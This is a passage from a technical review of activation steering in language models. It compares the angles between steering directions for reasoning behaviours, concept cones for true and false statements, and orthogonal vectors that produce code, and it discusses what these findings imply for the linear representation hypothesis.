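Within each model, confidence directions from five datasets had cosines of at least 0.85, so no two were more than 32 degrees apart. The cosine between the confidence and commitment directions averaged only 0.028 and never exceeded 0.122. Both directions still strongly affected the probability that the model would continue with a word such as "Wait". Between adding and subtracting the vector, that probability differed by roughly 60 to 75 percentage points for confidence and 55 to 80 for commitment.

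The confidence and commitment directions were much less alike in their effects on the ratings. In the same comparison, steering with the confidence direction moved the rating by 4.3 to 6.1 points, while steering with the commitment direction moved it by only 0.6 to 1.2 points. Steering with confidence partway through the reasoning also made the reasoning anywhere from about 1,300 tokens shorter to 2,500 tokens longer. Part of the angle between the two directions may come from the choice of token, since the confidence direction comes from the end of the inserted words and the commitment direction from the end of the proposal itself.

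### Vectors trained to raise accuracy

Researchers can also train a steering vector directly. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a single vector, added at one layer, by reinforcement learning. They rewarded correct answers to maths problems and kept the model's weights fixed. They repeated this separately for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The best single vector raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14 to 40 per cent for Qwen and from 12 to 25 per cent for Llama. Training all the weights raised it to 44 per cent for Qwen and 26 per cent for Llama.

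Vectors trained at different layers seem to raise accuracy in different ways. Sinii and colleagues tested whether the vector trained at one layer works by producing the same shift that training finds at a later layer. They followed the shift it causes through the model and compared it with the vector trained at each later layer. In the Qwen model, the shift from the layer 14 vector had a cosine of 0.53 with the vector trained at layer 15, but only 0.13 with the one trained at layer 19.

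The average shifts at the end of the model were much more alike. In the Qwen model, the average shifts from every layer except the last had pairwise cosines of at least 0.75. Averaging over tokens explains some of this similarity. For the earliest vector, the shifts at individual tokens had an average cosine of only 0.57 with their mean. By the relation between R and A, two individual shifts would typically be about 71 degrees apart.

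The vector trained at the last layer was the exception, since its effect had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with those of the other vectors. It was trained with a reward for correct answers, but it worked mainly by making the Qwen model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from that vector.

Sinii and colleagues also moved sets of vectors, one for every layer, between related models. They measured each transfer as a fraction of the gain the receiving model got from its own vectors. The median across the 14 transfers was about a third. The best transfer, from Qwen2.5-1.5B to its instruction-following version, produced 94 per cent of that gain. The worst, from the maths version of Qwen2.5-7B to the instruction-following version, lowered accuracy.

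They take this as a sign that further training largely preserves the directions. But they report accuracy for the transfers and not the angles between the two models' vectors. A transferred vector could help even if the receiving model's own vector points in a different direction. The cosines would be easy to compute, because related models have activations with the same number of dimensions.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

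A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one to look for features of reasoning. For each of 100 maths problems, they had GPT-4.1 write one solution in words and another in symbols. They measured each feature's average activation in each version, ranked the features by the size of the difference, and steered with a top-ranked feature.

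This subtraction was meant to remove irrelevant features, such as those for commas, but it would also remove a general reasoning feature if it were equally active in both versions. The remaining features distinguish words from symbols. For example, one concerned statements about how variables are related, and another numerical expressions. If a shared reasoning axis exists, this method is more likely to discard it than to find it.

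Since many models have no ready-made autoencoder, Li and colleagues also developed a method that works without one. It looks for the unit vector u that maximises

Σₚ |u·(xₚ − yₚ)|

where xₚ and yₚ are the average activations for the two versions of problem p. If the differences xₚ − yₚ all lie in a narrow cone, the best u points exactly along their sum, which is also the direction of the difference-of-means vector. Agreement between these two methods would therefore follow from the algebra and wouldn't be independent evidence for the direction.

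On one maths benchmark, steering with a feature raised the accuracy of a thinking model based on Llama 3.1 8B from 78.6 to 83.4 per cent, and steering with the second method raised it to 83.0 per cent. On 300 GSM8K questions, both methods raised accuracy from 82.7 to 85.7 per cent, or nine more correct answers. Li and colleagues report no angles between the directions, so it is unclear whether the two methods found similar directions or different ones that helped about equally. Steering with features also lengthened the answers to questions that the model had answered most briefly without steering, which could explain part of the gain.

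### Reasoning correctly

It is hard to tell whether a given step in an ordinary chain of reasoning is on the right track. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (*On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, 2026) avoided this problem by training a small, three-million-parameter model on a number puzzle called ChainSearch. The model has to combine some of six numbers to reach a target and can go back when it gets stuck. For example, with the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, 10 × 50 = 500 is a good first step because 500 − 75 = 425. After 6 × 75 = 450, the model can't reach the target without going back.

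Nwadike and colleagues looked for two correctness directions, one for whether the target could still be reached and one for whether the final answer would be right. They found each direction in two ways, with linear probes and with differences of means. For the final answer, they also optimised a vector directly to make correct answers more likely.

When computed as differences of means, the two correctness directions had cosine similarities of around 0.5 in the attention heads, which corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees. The methods often gave different directions even for the same kind of correctness. In the residual stream and the MLP outputs, the optimised vectors were barely closer than random vectors to the plane containing the other two.

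Some disagreement between methods is normal. Suppose correct and incorrect solutions differ on average by (5, 1), and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The difference of means points mostly along the first coordinate. The best linear probe divides each coordinate of that difference by its noise variance, which gives (0.05, 1) and so favours the less noisy second coordinate. The two directions are 76 degrees apart, although both come from the same mean difference. Dividing activations by their noise standard deviations first would make both directions (0.5, 1). A comparison across methods should therefore also report cosines after whitening.

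None of the correctness directions consistently improved reasoning. In one test on 256 puzzles, steering attention heads with differences of means corrected five wrong answers and made four right ones wrong, while the optimised vectors corrected five and made three wrong. The activations still contained information about correctness, since the probes could distinguish correct from incorrect solutions very well by the end of a solution.

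The contrast with Sinii and colleagues' large gains has two possible explanations. The ChainSearch model is small and was trained on one puzzle, so it may not represent correctness as a large model does. It also always writes out its search, so a vector can't help by getting it to start one.

### Which directions have been compared

| Directions | Cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Close** | | |
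| Four levels of difficulty | about 0.99 (8°) | Sheng and colleagues |
| Confidence on five datasets | at least 0.85 (32° or less) | Cheng and colleagues |
| Average final effects of vectors trained at different layers, except the last | at least 0.75 (41° or less) | Sinii and colleagues |
| Shortening, from five paraphrases | 0.754 on average (41°) | *VERS* |
| Backtracking in a thinking model and its original | about 0.74 (42°) | Ward and colleagues |
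| **In between** | | |
| Target within reach and final answer correct, in attention heads | around 0.5 (60°) | Nwadike and colleagues |
| Uncertainty and backtracking | moderate, heatmap only | Venhoff and colleagues |
| **Distant** | | |
| Most other pairs of reasoning behaviours | low, heatmap only | Venhoff and colleagues |
| Final effects of the last-layer vector and the others | about 0.21 (78°) | Sinii and colleagues |
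| Confidence and commitment | 0.028 on average (88°) | Cheng and colleagues |
| **Not compared in these studies** | | |
| A step-by-step request and backtracking or uncertainty | – | – |
| Difficulty and backtracking or uncertainty | – | – |
| Vectors trained for accuracy and differences of means | – | – |
| Autoencoder features and any other reasoning direction | – | – |

Most of the close pairs are directions for the same behaviour, measured by the same method on different data. Comparisons that would show whether different kinds of reasoning share an axis are missing.

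Several of these comparisons would take little work. Venhoff and colleagues, Ward and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all used the same thinking model, DeepSeek's version of Llama 3.1 8B. They worked at different layers, so comparing their vectors would require recomputing them at a common layer. Sheng and colleagues used two smaller Qwen-based models that Venhoff and colleagues also used, so the difficulty and backtracking directions could be compared directly in those models.

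### One axis or a shared effect on length

The confidence and commitment directions are almost at right angles, so a single axis probably doesn't account for everything that controls when a model stops reasoning. The close pairs could still be variations on one reasoning axis.

Alternatively, the directions could be different but share a component because they all lengthen the output. Harder problems, doubt and backtracking all go with longer reasoning. The directions might lengthen it by making the marker that ends the reasoning less likely, since any vector that does this will prolong the reasoning, whatever else it does. This shared effect on length could explain why the uncertainty and backtracking directions are similar, without a common axis for reasoning.

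However, the length explanation fits the confidence and commitment directions poorly. Their cosine is 0.028, so if they shared only a length component, and each had the same cosine with it, that cosine would be √0.028, or about 0.17. The length component would then make up only about 3 per cent of each vector's squared norm. The explanation also fits Kayan and Zhang's cone poorly, because asking the model to think step by step barely changed the length of its answers and slightly shortened them on AQuA-RAT.

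To decide between the two readings, researchers could remove the length direction and measure the cosines again. Let ℓ be a unit vector for length, let a and b be the cosines of two reasoning directions with ℓ, and let c be their cosine with each other. Once the component along ℓ is gone, their cosine is

c′ = (c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose the backtracking and uncertainty directions have a cosine of 0.5. If each has a cosine of 0.7 with the length direction, c′ is 0.02, and length explains nearly all of their similarity. If each has a cosine of 0.3 with the length direction, c′ is 0.45, and length explains very little of it.

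The length direction has to come from text that involves no reasoning, such as long and short descriptions of a harbour. A direction computed from long and short chains of reasoning could contain the reasoning axis, and removing that direction would make the axis disappear even if it were real. All the directions should also come from the same model, layer and kind of token position.

When there is a difference vector for each question, regression offers another way to correct for length:

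dᵢ = m + b·log(Nᵢ/Nᵢ′) + eᵢ

Here Nᵢ and Nᵢ′ are the lengths of the model's output with and without the behaviour, and b is now a vector describing how the difference changes with length. The vector m is the predicted difference for a question when the two lengths are equal. Researchers could estimate m for each behaviour and compare the results.

Correcting for the length of the reasoning can reverse a finding. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) studied the path that activations follow as a model writes its reasoning, using 1,500 problems in programming, maths and logic. They measured how direct each path was by dividing the straight-line distance from start to finish by the total distance travelled. Longer paths tend to score lower on this measure simply because they have more steps. A random walk with four times as many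 steps is typically half as direct. Harder problems at first seemed to produce less direct paths, but after the researchers removed the part of directness that length predicted, harder problems produced more direct paths in all three subjects.

Correcting for length could also remove too much, because backtracking necessarily adds text. To test whether length explains why the backtracking and uncertainty directions are similar, researchers could remove the length component from both and steer with the remainders at equal strength. If the remainders still had a high cosine similarity and each increased both behaviours, length couldn't fully explain the original similarity. If they were nearly orthogonal and each increased only its own behaviour, the original similarity would have come mostly from length.

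## Directions that are far apart and have the same effect

Two steering vectors can be at right angles and still change a model's behaviour in the same way. For example, if only the first coordinate of an activation affects the answer, adding (1, 1) has the same effect as adding the perpendicular vector (1, −1), because both raise the first coordinate by 1.

### How many orthogonal vectors can share an effect

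For small changes, the effect of a steering vector depends only on its component along one direction, the gradient. This is the direction in which a small step increases the behaviour fastest. Let g be a unit vector along the gradient, and let v₁ to vₙ be unit vectors at right angles to one another. We can use v₁ to vₙ as coordinate axes, so their cosines with g are n of g's coordinates. The squares of all the coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, which gives

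(v₁·g)² + (v₂·g)² + … + (vₙ·g)² ≤ 1

If n orthogonal vectors all have the same cosine c with the gradient, then n·c² ≤ 1, so c can be at most 1/√n. There can be as many of these vectors as the space has dimensions, but the more there are, the larger the angle each must make with the gradient and the longer each must be to have the same effect.

| Orthogonal vectors | Largest cosine each can have with the gradient | Angle | Length that matches a vector of length 1 along the gradient |
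|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 45° | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 63° | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 77° | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 84° | 10 |
| 800 | 0.035 | 88° | 28 |

The vectors reach the limit when the gradient lies along their central axis. For five vectors, this axis is (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅)/√5, and its cosine with each of them is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Each vector is about 63 degrees from the axis and 90 degrees from the other four, so a set of directions can share an axis without forming a narrow cone.

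*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* makes a similar argument about changes that leave the model's output scores the same. To first order, adding such a change to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same effect, so behaviour alone can't identify a unique direction. However, a change that has no effect on one prompt may affect the output on another.

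The paper's experiments are less convincing than its algebra. They covered five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Adding a random vector of length 1, at right angles to the steering vector, changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. But if the steering vector had a length of about 4.5, like Kayan and Zhang's cluster centres, adding the random vector turned it by only 13 degrees.

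Another experiment compared the difference-of-means vector with the first principal component. Their cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were 123 degrees apart and gave nearly the same scores. This shows that distant directions can have the same effect only if both vectors changed the sentiment a lot, because two vectors that do nothing also give the same scores. A quick check would be to reverse the principal component, whose sign is arbitrary. If it affects sentiment, the effect should reverse too.

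*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) splits a steering vector into a part along an axis and a part perpendicular to it, and proposes that the direction of the perpendicular part helps determine whether a given input is sensitive to steering. If so, two vectors with the same component along the axis could have different effects.

### Concept cones for true and false statements

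Claiming that a behaviour has a concept cone is stronger than claiming that a few orthogonal vectors produce it, because every non-negative combination of the cone's basis directions must also produce the behaviour. Yu and colleagues searched for concept cones in five Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models. They gave the models simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and types of animal, and asked them to answer "Yes" if a statement was true and "No" if it was false. The models nearly always answered correctly without steering.

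The search adjusts a set of orthogonal unit vectors by gradient descent to make a weighted sum of three penalties as small as possible:

L = w₁·L_add + w₂·L_ablate + w₃·L_retain

L_add is large if adding a direction fails to make the model answer "Yes" to false statements. L_ablate is large if removing the direction fails to make the model answer "No" to true ones. L_retain is large if the intervention changes the model's responses to unrelated instructions.

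For each cone, Yu and colleagues drew 64 random combinations of the basis directions and counted how often intervening with them switched the model's answer. The table gives the average percentage of answers switched. The one-dimensional cone is the difference-of-means direction.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
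| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The three larger models seem to have cones of at least five dimensions, while the two smaller ones do much worse. Some of the low figures may come from the search rather than the model. In Qwen2.5 3B, the two-dimensional cone did worse than the four-dimensional one, even though every four-dimensional cone contains two-dimensional cones.

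High averages over mixtures of the basis directions don't rule out a single underlying axis. Yu and colleagues drew each coefficient uniformly from a range, so with five dimensions a typical mixture is only about 30 degrees from the cone's centre. If the model represented truth along the central axis alone, ablating a direction 30 degrees away would remove three quarters of the signal, while ablating a basis direction, 63 degrees away, would remove only a fifth. These fractions are only a rough guide because the ablation acts at every layer. Separate results for the basis directions would be more informative than an average over mixtures.

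The comparison with the difference-of-means direction is better evidence that distant directions can have the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, the centre of the five-dimensional cone is 84 degrees from that direction, yet both the cone and the direction switched nearly all the answers. One of the cone's basis directions had a cosine of 0.23 with the difference-of-means direction, and the other four had cosines below 0.00000001 in magnitude. Random directions in thousands of dimensions typically have cosines of around 0.02, so the search procedure almost certainly imposed these near-zero values, and they don't show how the model represents truth.

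However, the directions might all promote agreement rather than truth. Adding a direction had to turn "No" into "Yes", and removing it had to turn "Yes" into "No", so a direction for agreeing would pass both tests. Yu and colleagues got similar results with "true" and "false" as the permitted answers, but "true" also expresses agreement. When the answer was unrestricted, the models sometimes replied with words such as "Sí" and "Nein", so the directions don't just promote one English word. A better control would be to ask whether each statement is false. Adding a truth direction should then make the model answer "No", while adding an agreement direction should still make it answer "Yes".

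The test for side effects would probably miss an agreement direction too. It used 200 unrelated instructions, such as requests to summarise or rewrite a text, and measured the change in the model's output probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. The average divergences were between 0.026 and 0.045. Low values were likely because the search had penalised such changes and Yu and colleagues excluded cones with a divergence above 0.1. Unrelated yes-or-no questions would have been a harder test.

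The method also failed for some concepts. Yu and colleagues found no meaningful cone for the sentiment of film reviews, and for toxicity they couldn't find even one valid direction to build a cone from. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found concept cones of up to five dimensions for refusal in every model they tested.

### More than 800 vectors that produce code

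In an experiment posted on an online forum in 2024, a search found more than 800 orthogonal vectors that each made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with 2,048-dimensional activations, write code. The search began with a vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python when added at layer 8. Each later vector had to be at right angles to all the earlier ones and produce nearly the same average activation at layer 16 as the first, on one prompt.

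The search produced 1,558 vectors before their lengths fell to zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, usually in Python, and the effect carried over to other prompts. Most vectors after about the thousandth did not make it write code. The same method found roughly 800 vectors that made the model pose science problems and roughly 800 that made it answer like an alien species. The number of vectors for a behaviour therefore probably depends more on how layers 9 to 16 process activations than on how many ways the model can represent code.

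Some commenters suggested a first-order explanation. Each vector might have a small component along a single code direction, and the rest of the vector might have little effect. By the bound above, 800 orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of at most 0.035 with that direction. Such small cosines would explain why the new vectors needed a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.7 along the code direction. The original would need a cosine of only 0.1 to have the same component.

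This explanation leads to two surprising predictions that are easy to test. First, a vector of length 0.7 should be enough to make the model write code if it points exactly along the code direction. Second, about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should also make the model write code. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.022, so about that fraction of random directions have a cosine of at least 0.035 with the code direction.

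Averaging the vectors contradicted the simplest version of the first-order account. The average of 20 vectors has the same component along the code direction as a typical one of them, while the parts at right angles partly cancel, so it should work at least as well as the individual vectors. But it produced no code. Averaging also shortens vectors: the average of 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 has a length of only 4.5. After rescaling to make up for the lost length, averages of the code vectors did produce code. The vectors may well share a component, but the total size of the change also matters, which a first-order account can't explain.

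### Why searches spread directions out and averages bring them together

These studies search only for directions at right angles to each other, so a concept cone's basis directions would be 90 degrees apart even if one direction worked best and the others were less effective. The search tests whether directions that far apart can still have the same effect.

Averaging has the opposite effect, because averages of large groups lie close together even when the individual difference vectors don't. The 90 degrees between basis directions and the 8 to 22 degrees between Kayan and Zhang's cluster centres therefore depend heavily on the methods that produced them.

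For a fairer comparison, researchers could remove both influences by running the search many times from random starting points, without requiring right angles. They could then compare the angles between the resulting directions with the angles between individual difference vectors for the same behaviour, in the same model and layer. If the searches all ended near the mean difference vector, that direction would be special in a way that a concept cone can't reveal.

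Trained vectors can be far apart even without such a requirement. Heyman and Vandeputte trained steering vectors to reproduce the activations that a steering prompt causes. When they trained vectors for all layers together, different training methods gave vectors with low cosine similarity, even at layers where the steered activations closely matched the target. The jointly trained vectors were also nearly at right angles to vectors trained for one layer at a time. Heyman and Vandeputte attribute this to the joint training, which shapes each vector partly by its effect on later layers. For example, if the layers pass added vectors on unchanged, adding (1, 0) at one layer and (0, 1) at the next gives the same final activations as adding them in the reverse order, even though the two vectors used at each layer are at right angles.

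To test for orthogonal substitutes in reasoning, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to solve maths problems, as the original vectors did, but at right angles to them. Neither matched the original's accuracy. The bound may partly explain why. If the original had a cosine of 0.9 with the best direction, an orthogonal vector could have a cosine of at most 0.44, and would need to be about twice as long for the same first-order effect. The extra length could itself do damage. But two failed attempts don't prove that no substitute exists, and a slightly worse vector might still count as having the same effect.

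### Orthogonal directions can still affect each other

If two directions are at right angles, removing one from an activation leaves the component along the other unchanged. This is guaranteed only at the layer where the removal happens, because later layers can mix the two.

Removing one direction from an activation can reduce the later signal along another, even when the two are orthogonal. For example, suppose an activation has a component of 1 along each of two orthogonal directions, r and v, and the next layer reads the component along r and adds the same amount along v. The component along v is then 2. If we remove r first, the layer adds nothing, so the component along v stays at 1.

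Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of dependence in real models. Removing either of two orthogonal directions for the same behaviour weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer examined. They also found several directions that nearly met this standard and still had the same kind of effect.

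A basis of five orthogonal directions therefore doesn't imply five separate mechanisms, because all five could feed into one later computation. Representational independence is better evidence of separate mechanisms, but it isn't proof. Two directions could leave each other's signals unchanged and still both feed into a third direction that the test doesn't measure.

### Whether distant vectors converge in later layers

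A behaviour could still have a single direction even if the vectors that produce it are far apart at the layer where researchers compare them, because those vectors might all lead to the same direction a few layers later.

For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the residual stream are 90 degrees apart. If later layers respond only to the first coordinate, and together add ten times its value to that same coordinate, the vectors become (11, 1) and (11, −1), which are about 10 degrees apart. The original difference remains, because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, but it is now small compared with the first coordinate the vectors share.

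Llama 3 computes about 128,000 token scores from the 4,096 numbers in its final activation, so two different final activations almost always give different scores. If two steering vectors change all the scores in exactly the same way, their effects on the final activation must therefore be nearly identical. Convergence between their effects is only informative if it happens well before the last layer. Vectors that produce the same kind of behaviour but not the same scores, such as code that differs only in its variable names, don't have to converge even at the last layer.

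The effects of the vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained converge as they pass through the model. At layer 19, the shifts that the layer 14 vector causes at individual tokens have an average cosine of 0.13 with the layer 19 vector and 0.63 with their own mean. If the shifts are similar in length, their mean has a cosine of about 0.13/0.63, or 0.21, with the layer 19 vector, which is an angle of about 78 degrees. By the end of the model, the mean shifts from the two vectors are at most 41 degrees apart. The two vectors still belong to different groups, because the final effects of vectors from layers 0 to 17 are more similar to one another than to those of vectors from layers 18 to 26.

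The code vectors also seem to converge. One reader added them at layer 8 on a new prompt and found that the resulting activations at layer 16 were very similar, while random vectors gave much lower cosines. But the code vectors came from a search for vectors that matched the original's activations at layer 16. The result therefore confirms that the match carries over to another prompt, but not that vectors with the same effect tend to converge when the search doesn't require it.

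A proper test would start with orthogonal vectors chosen only for their effect on the model's output. For each vector v and each later layer m, a researcher would record the shift it causes,

Δₘ(v) = hₘ(with v) − hₘ(without v)

and measure the cosines between the shifts from different vectors. Vectors of equal effect on other behaviours would provide a baseline, because any strong intervention might push later activations in a common direction. The comparison should cover individual prompts as well as averages.

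The text has to be the same in every run. If two vectors make a model write similar code, the model also processes that code as input, which alone makes its activations more alike. A researcher can avoid this by measuring the shifts at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, or by feeding the same fixed text to every steered version.

If the shifts converge, the researcher can test whether the behaviour depends on their common direction by adding each vector at the early layer and resetting the later activation's component along that direction to its unsteered value. If all the vectors stop working, they act through that direction, and the distance between them at the early layer reflects different ways of producing the same later shift. If some still work, the behaviour can be produced in at least one other way. Changing the later activation by the same amount along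 a random direction would show whether any change of that size disrupts the behaviour.

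## What a shared axis says about linear representation

Kayan and Zhang take their narrow cone as support for the linear representation hypothesis. How much support it gives depends on what "linear" means. Park and colleagues distinguish three senses, and we can add a fourth, that the concept occupies a single dimension.

### Four claims that can come apart

The table shows what each arrangement of individual difference vectors would imply. It covers individual vectors because their averages can form a narrow cone even when the vectors themselves don't.

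| Claim | Narrow cone | Wide spread | Real clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the concept | Likely, not certain | Possible | Possible |
| Adding one vector changes it | Untested | Possible, using the mean | Possible, though one vector per cluster may work better |
| Difference vectors are parallel | Nearly true | False, unless the pairs also change other things | True within clusters at most |
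| It occupies one dimension | Roughly, but small deviations may matter | Only if the spread is noise | Only if the clusters reflect something else, such as topic |

Perfectly parallel difference vectors don't guarantee a working probe. Suppose a request always adds exactly (1, 0) to the activation, but the first coordinate already varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10. A probe on that coordinate would distinguish prompts with the request from those without it only 52 per cent of the time. A probe can also work when the difference vectors are far from parallel. The vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5) are 157 degrees apart, but if the first coordinate is always 0 without the request and 1 with it, a probe on that coordinate classifies every prompt correctly.

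A narrow cone also doesn't show that adding its axis will change the model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a model forms a representation, which probes test, and whether later layers use it, which only interventions test. Difference vectors are evidence about whether the representation forms, while concept cones are evidence about whether later layers use it.

Extra dimensions can be easy to miss in a narrow cone too. The vectors (10, cos θ, sin θ) all lie within 6 degrees of the axis (10, 0, 0), which accounts for 99 per cent of their squared length. The angle θ could still indicate whether the model is setting up an equation or working backwards.

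Real clusters may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes classified pieces as black or white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but as "mine" or "yours" with 99 per cent accuracy. Changing a piece from black to white turns "mine" into "yours" when Black is to move, and does the reverse when White is. The difference vectors for "black to white" should therefore form two opposite clusters, even though a single direction works well for the slightly different concept of "mine" versus "yours".

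Results also depend on the choice of data. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of the problems in one analogy test and under 30 per cent in a larger one. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name the model, the layer, the concept and the data, and to say whether it concerns formation or use. By that standard, Kayan and Zhang's cone is evidence about formation, mostly at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, and the concept is whatever separates prompts with one particular request from prompts without it.

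### Why changing a single concept should give parallel directions

There is a formal reason to expect parallel difference vectors, at least at the end of the model. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation λ by a vector γ for each token to get that token's score. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore

λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

and if a change of prompt moves λ by Δ, the log-odds change by Δ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

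Park and colleagues assume that each concept has a direction among the word vectors, so that γ(queen) − γ(king) is parallel to γ(woman) − γ(man). They consider pairs of prompts where switching from one to the other makes a female word more likely but doesn't affect any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language or capitalisation. For such a pair, Δ must have a positive dot product with the gender direction and a dot product of zero with the directions of those other concepts.

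In three dimensions, suppose the word directions are (1, 1, 0) for gender, (0, 1, 0) for French and (0, 0, 1) for capital letters. A difference vector Δ at right angles to the last two must have the form (t, 0, 0), and it raises the odds of a female word only if t is positive. All prompt pairs that change only gender therefore have parallel difference vectors. These vectors lie 45 degrees from (1, 1, 0), the direction used to read gender, so reading a concept and changing it can require different vectors even when both are linear.

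In 4,096 dimensions, the argument requires 4,095 independent concepts to stay fixed. If only 3,000 stay fixed, the difference vectors could still point anywhere in a 1,096-dimensional space. A request to think step by step probably changes several concepts at once, so neither a wide spread nor a narrow cone of its difference vectors would test the theorem.

Park and colleagues tested whether word pairs for the same concept differ in a shared direction in Llama 2 7B, using 27 concepts such as verb forms, gender and language. They compared each pair's difference with the average of the other pairs for that concept. For 26 concepts, the differences aligned with that average much better than 100,000 differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

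### Where the parallel word vectors might come from

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, try to derive what Park and colleagues assume. Take contexts that leave gender open, such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a". Suppose that in every such context the model gives the same odds of male to female for every pair of words. Then

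λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = λ·(γ(woman) − γ(man))

for all of these contexts, so the two word differences must be identical in every direction that the contexts span. They may differ in other directions.

The condition is very demanding, because "nun" against "monk" would need the same odds as "queen" against "king" in every context. Jiang and colleagues also call it restrictive, and they offer a second explanation based on training. If the context vectors stay fixed, learning to predict gender amounts to training a classifier that separates male contexts from female ones. Training by gradient descent keeps lengthening each word difference along the direction that separates the contexts by the widest margin, wherever the difference pointed at first. The cosine between any two of these differences therefore approaches 1 as training continues. The proof covers only this simplified part of training.

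Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, build on these arguments to explain why steering works. They credit Park and colleagues with showing that all directions which raise a concept's odds are parallel if

p(c | λ(x)) / p(c′ | λ(x)) = p(c) / p(c′)

where c is the concept, c′ is its absence and x is the prompt. This is closer to the condition of Jiang and colleagues. Taken literally for every prompt, it would mean that no prompt ever changes the odds of the concept. It makes sense for contexts that leave the concept open, but the result then concerns differences between words, not between prompts.

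### A constant shift in log-odds

The prediction that Bigelow and colleagues go on to test doesn't depend on that step. If a linear readout of the activation gives the log-odds of a behaviour, adding a vector with strength m shifts them by a constant times m, whatever the prompt. Examples of the behaviour in the prompt shift them further, with diminishing returns. Together,

log-odds = a·m + b + k·N^p

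where N is the number of examples, p is less than 1, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. A shift of 2 in the log-odds raises a probability of 12 per cent to 50, and one of 50 per cent to 88, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve as m increases.

The formula was tested on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. The model saw up to 128 examples of in-character answers, then answered yes or no to whether it would say a given statement. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples are needed before the model adopts the persona, with a correlation of 0.97. It failed at large steering strengths, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

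This is good evidence that adding one vector changes a concept, but almost no evidence about whether difference vectors are parallel. The shift depends only on the added vector's component along the readout direction, so the difference vectors that were averaged could point in very different directions.

The formula also describes averages over many questions. In the tests by Braun and colleagues, steering often shifted the log-odds for individual questions the wrong way, which would not happen if every question had the same shift. A readout can therefore be linear on average while individual questions respond quite differently.

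### Why angles depend on coordinates

Stretching the second coordinate of every activation fivefold, as in the earlier example, moves the difference vectors (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) from 23 to 90 degrees apart, so a narrow cone becomes a wide one. The stretch doesn't change what a linear probe can measure, because any such probe can compensate by dividing its second weight by five. For example, a probe with weights (2, 3) gives 2.6 for the first vector before the stretch, and a probe with weights (2, 0.6) gives 2.6 for it afterwards.

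*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* sorts common measurements by the changes of coordinates they survive:

| Measurement | Stretching one coordinate | Scaling all coordinates equally | Rotating the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether vectors are exactly parallel | Same | Same | Same |
| Number of dimensions they span | Same | Same | Same |
| Cosine similarity | Can change | Same | Same |
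| Order of the principal components | Can change | Same | Same |
| Length | Can change | Changes | Same |

k-means depends on distances, so stretching can also change which clusters it finds.

Stretching the activation space changes probes and steering vectors in opposite ways, which complicates comparisons between them. Suppose both are (1, 1), so the angle between them is zero. Stretching the second coordinate fivefold changes the steering vector to (1, 5) and the adjusted probe to (1, 0.2), which are 67 degrees apart. Their dot product, which gives the vector's effect on the probe's output, is 2 both before and after the stretch.

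Whether this freedom exists depends on where in the model the activations come from. In standard attention, queries and keys are the vectors that determine which tokens attend to which, and the model uses them only through their dot products. Stretching the queries along one direction and shrinking the keys along it by the same factor changes no output, so the angles between keys are partly an accident of training. The same change leaves the residual stream untouched, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there.

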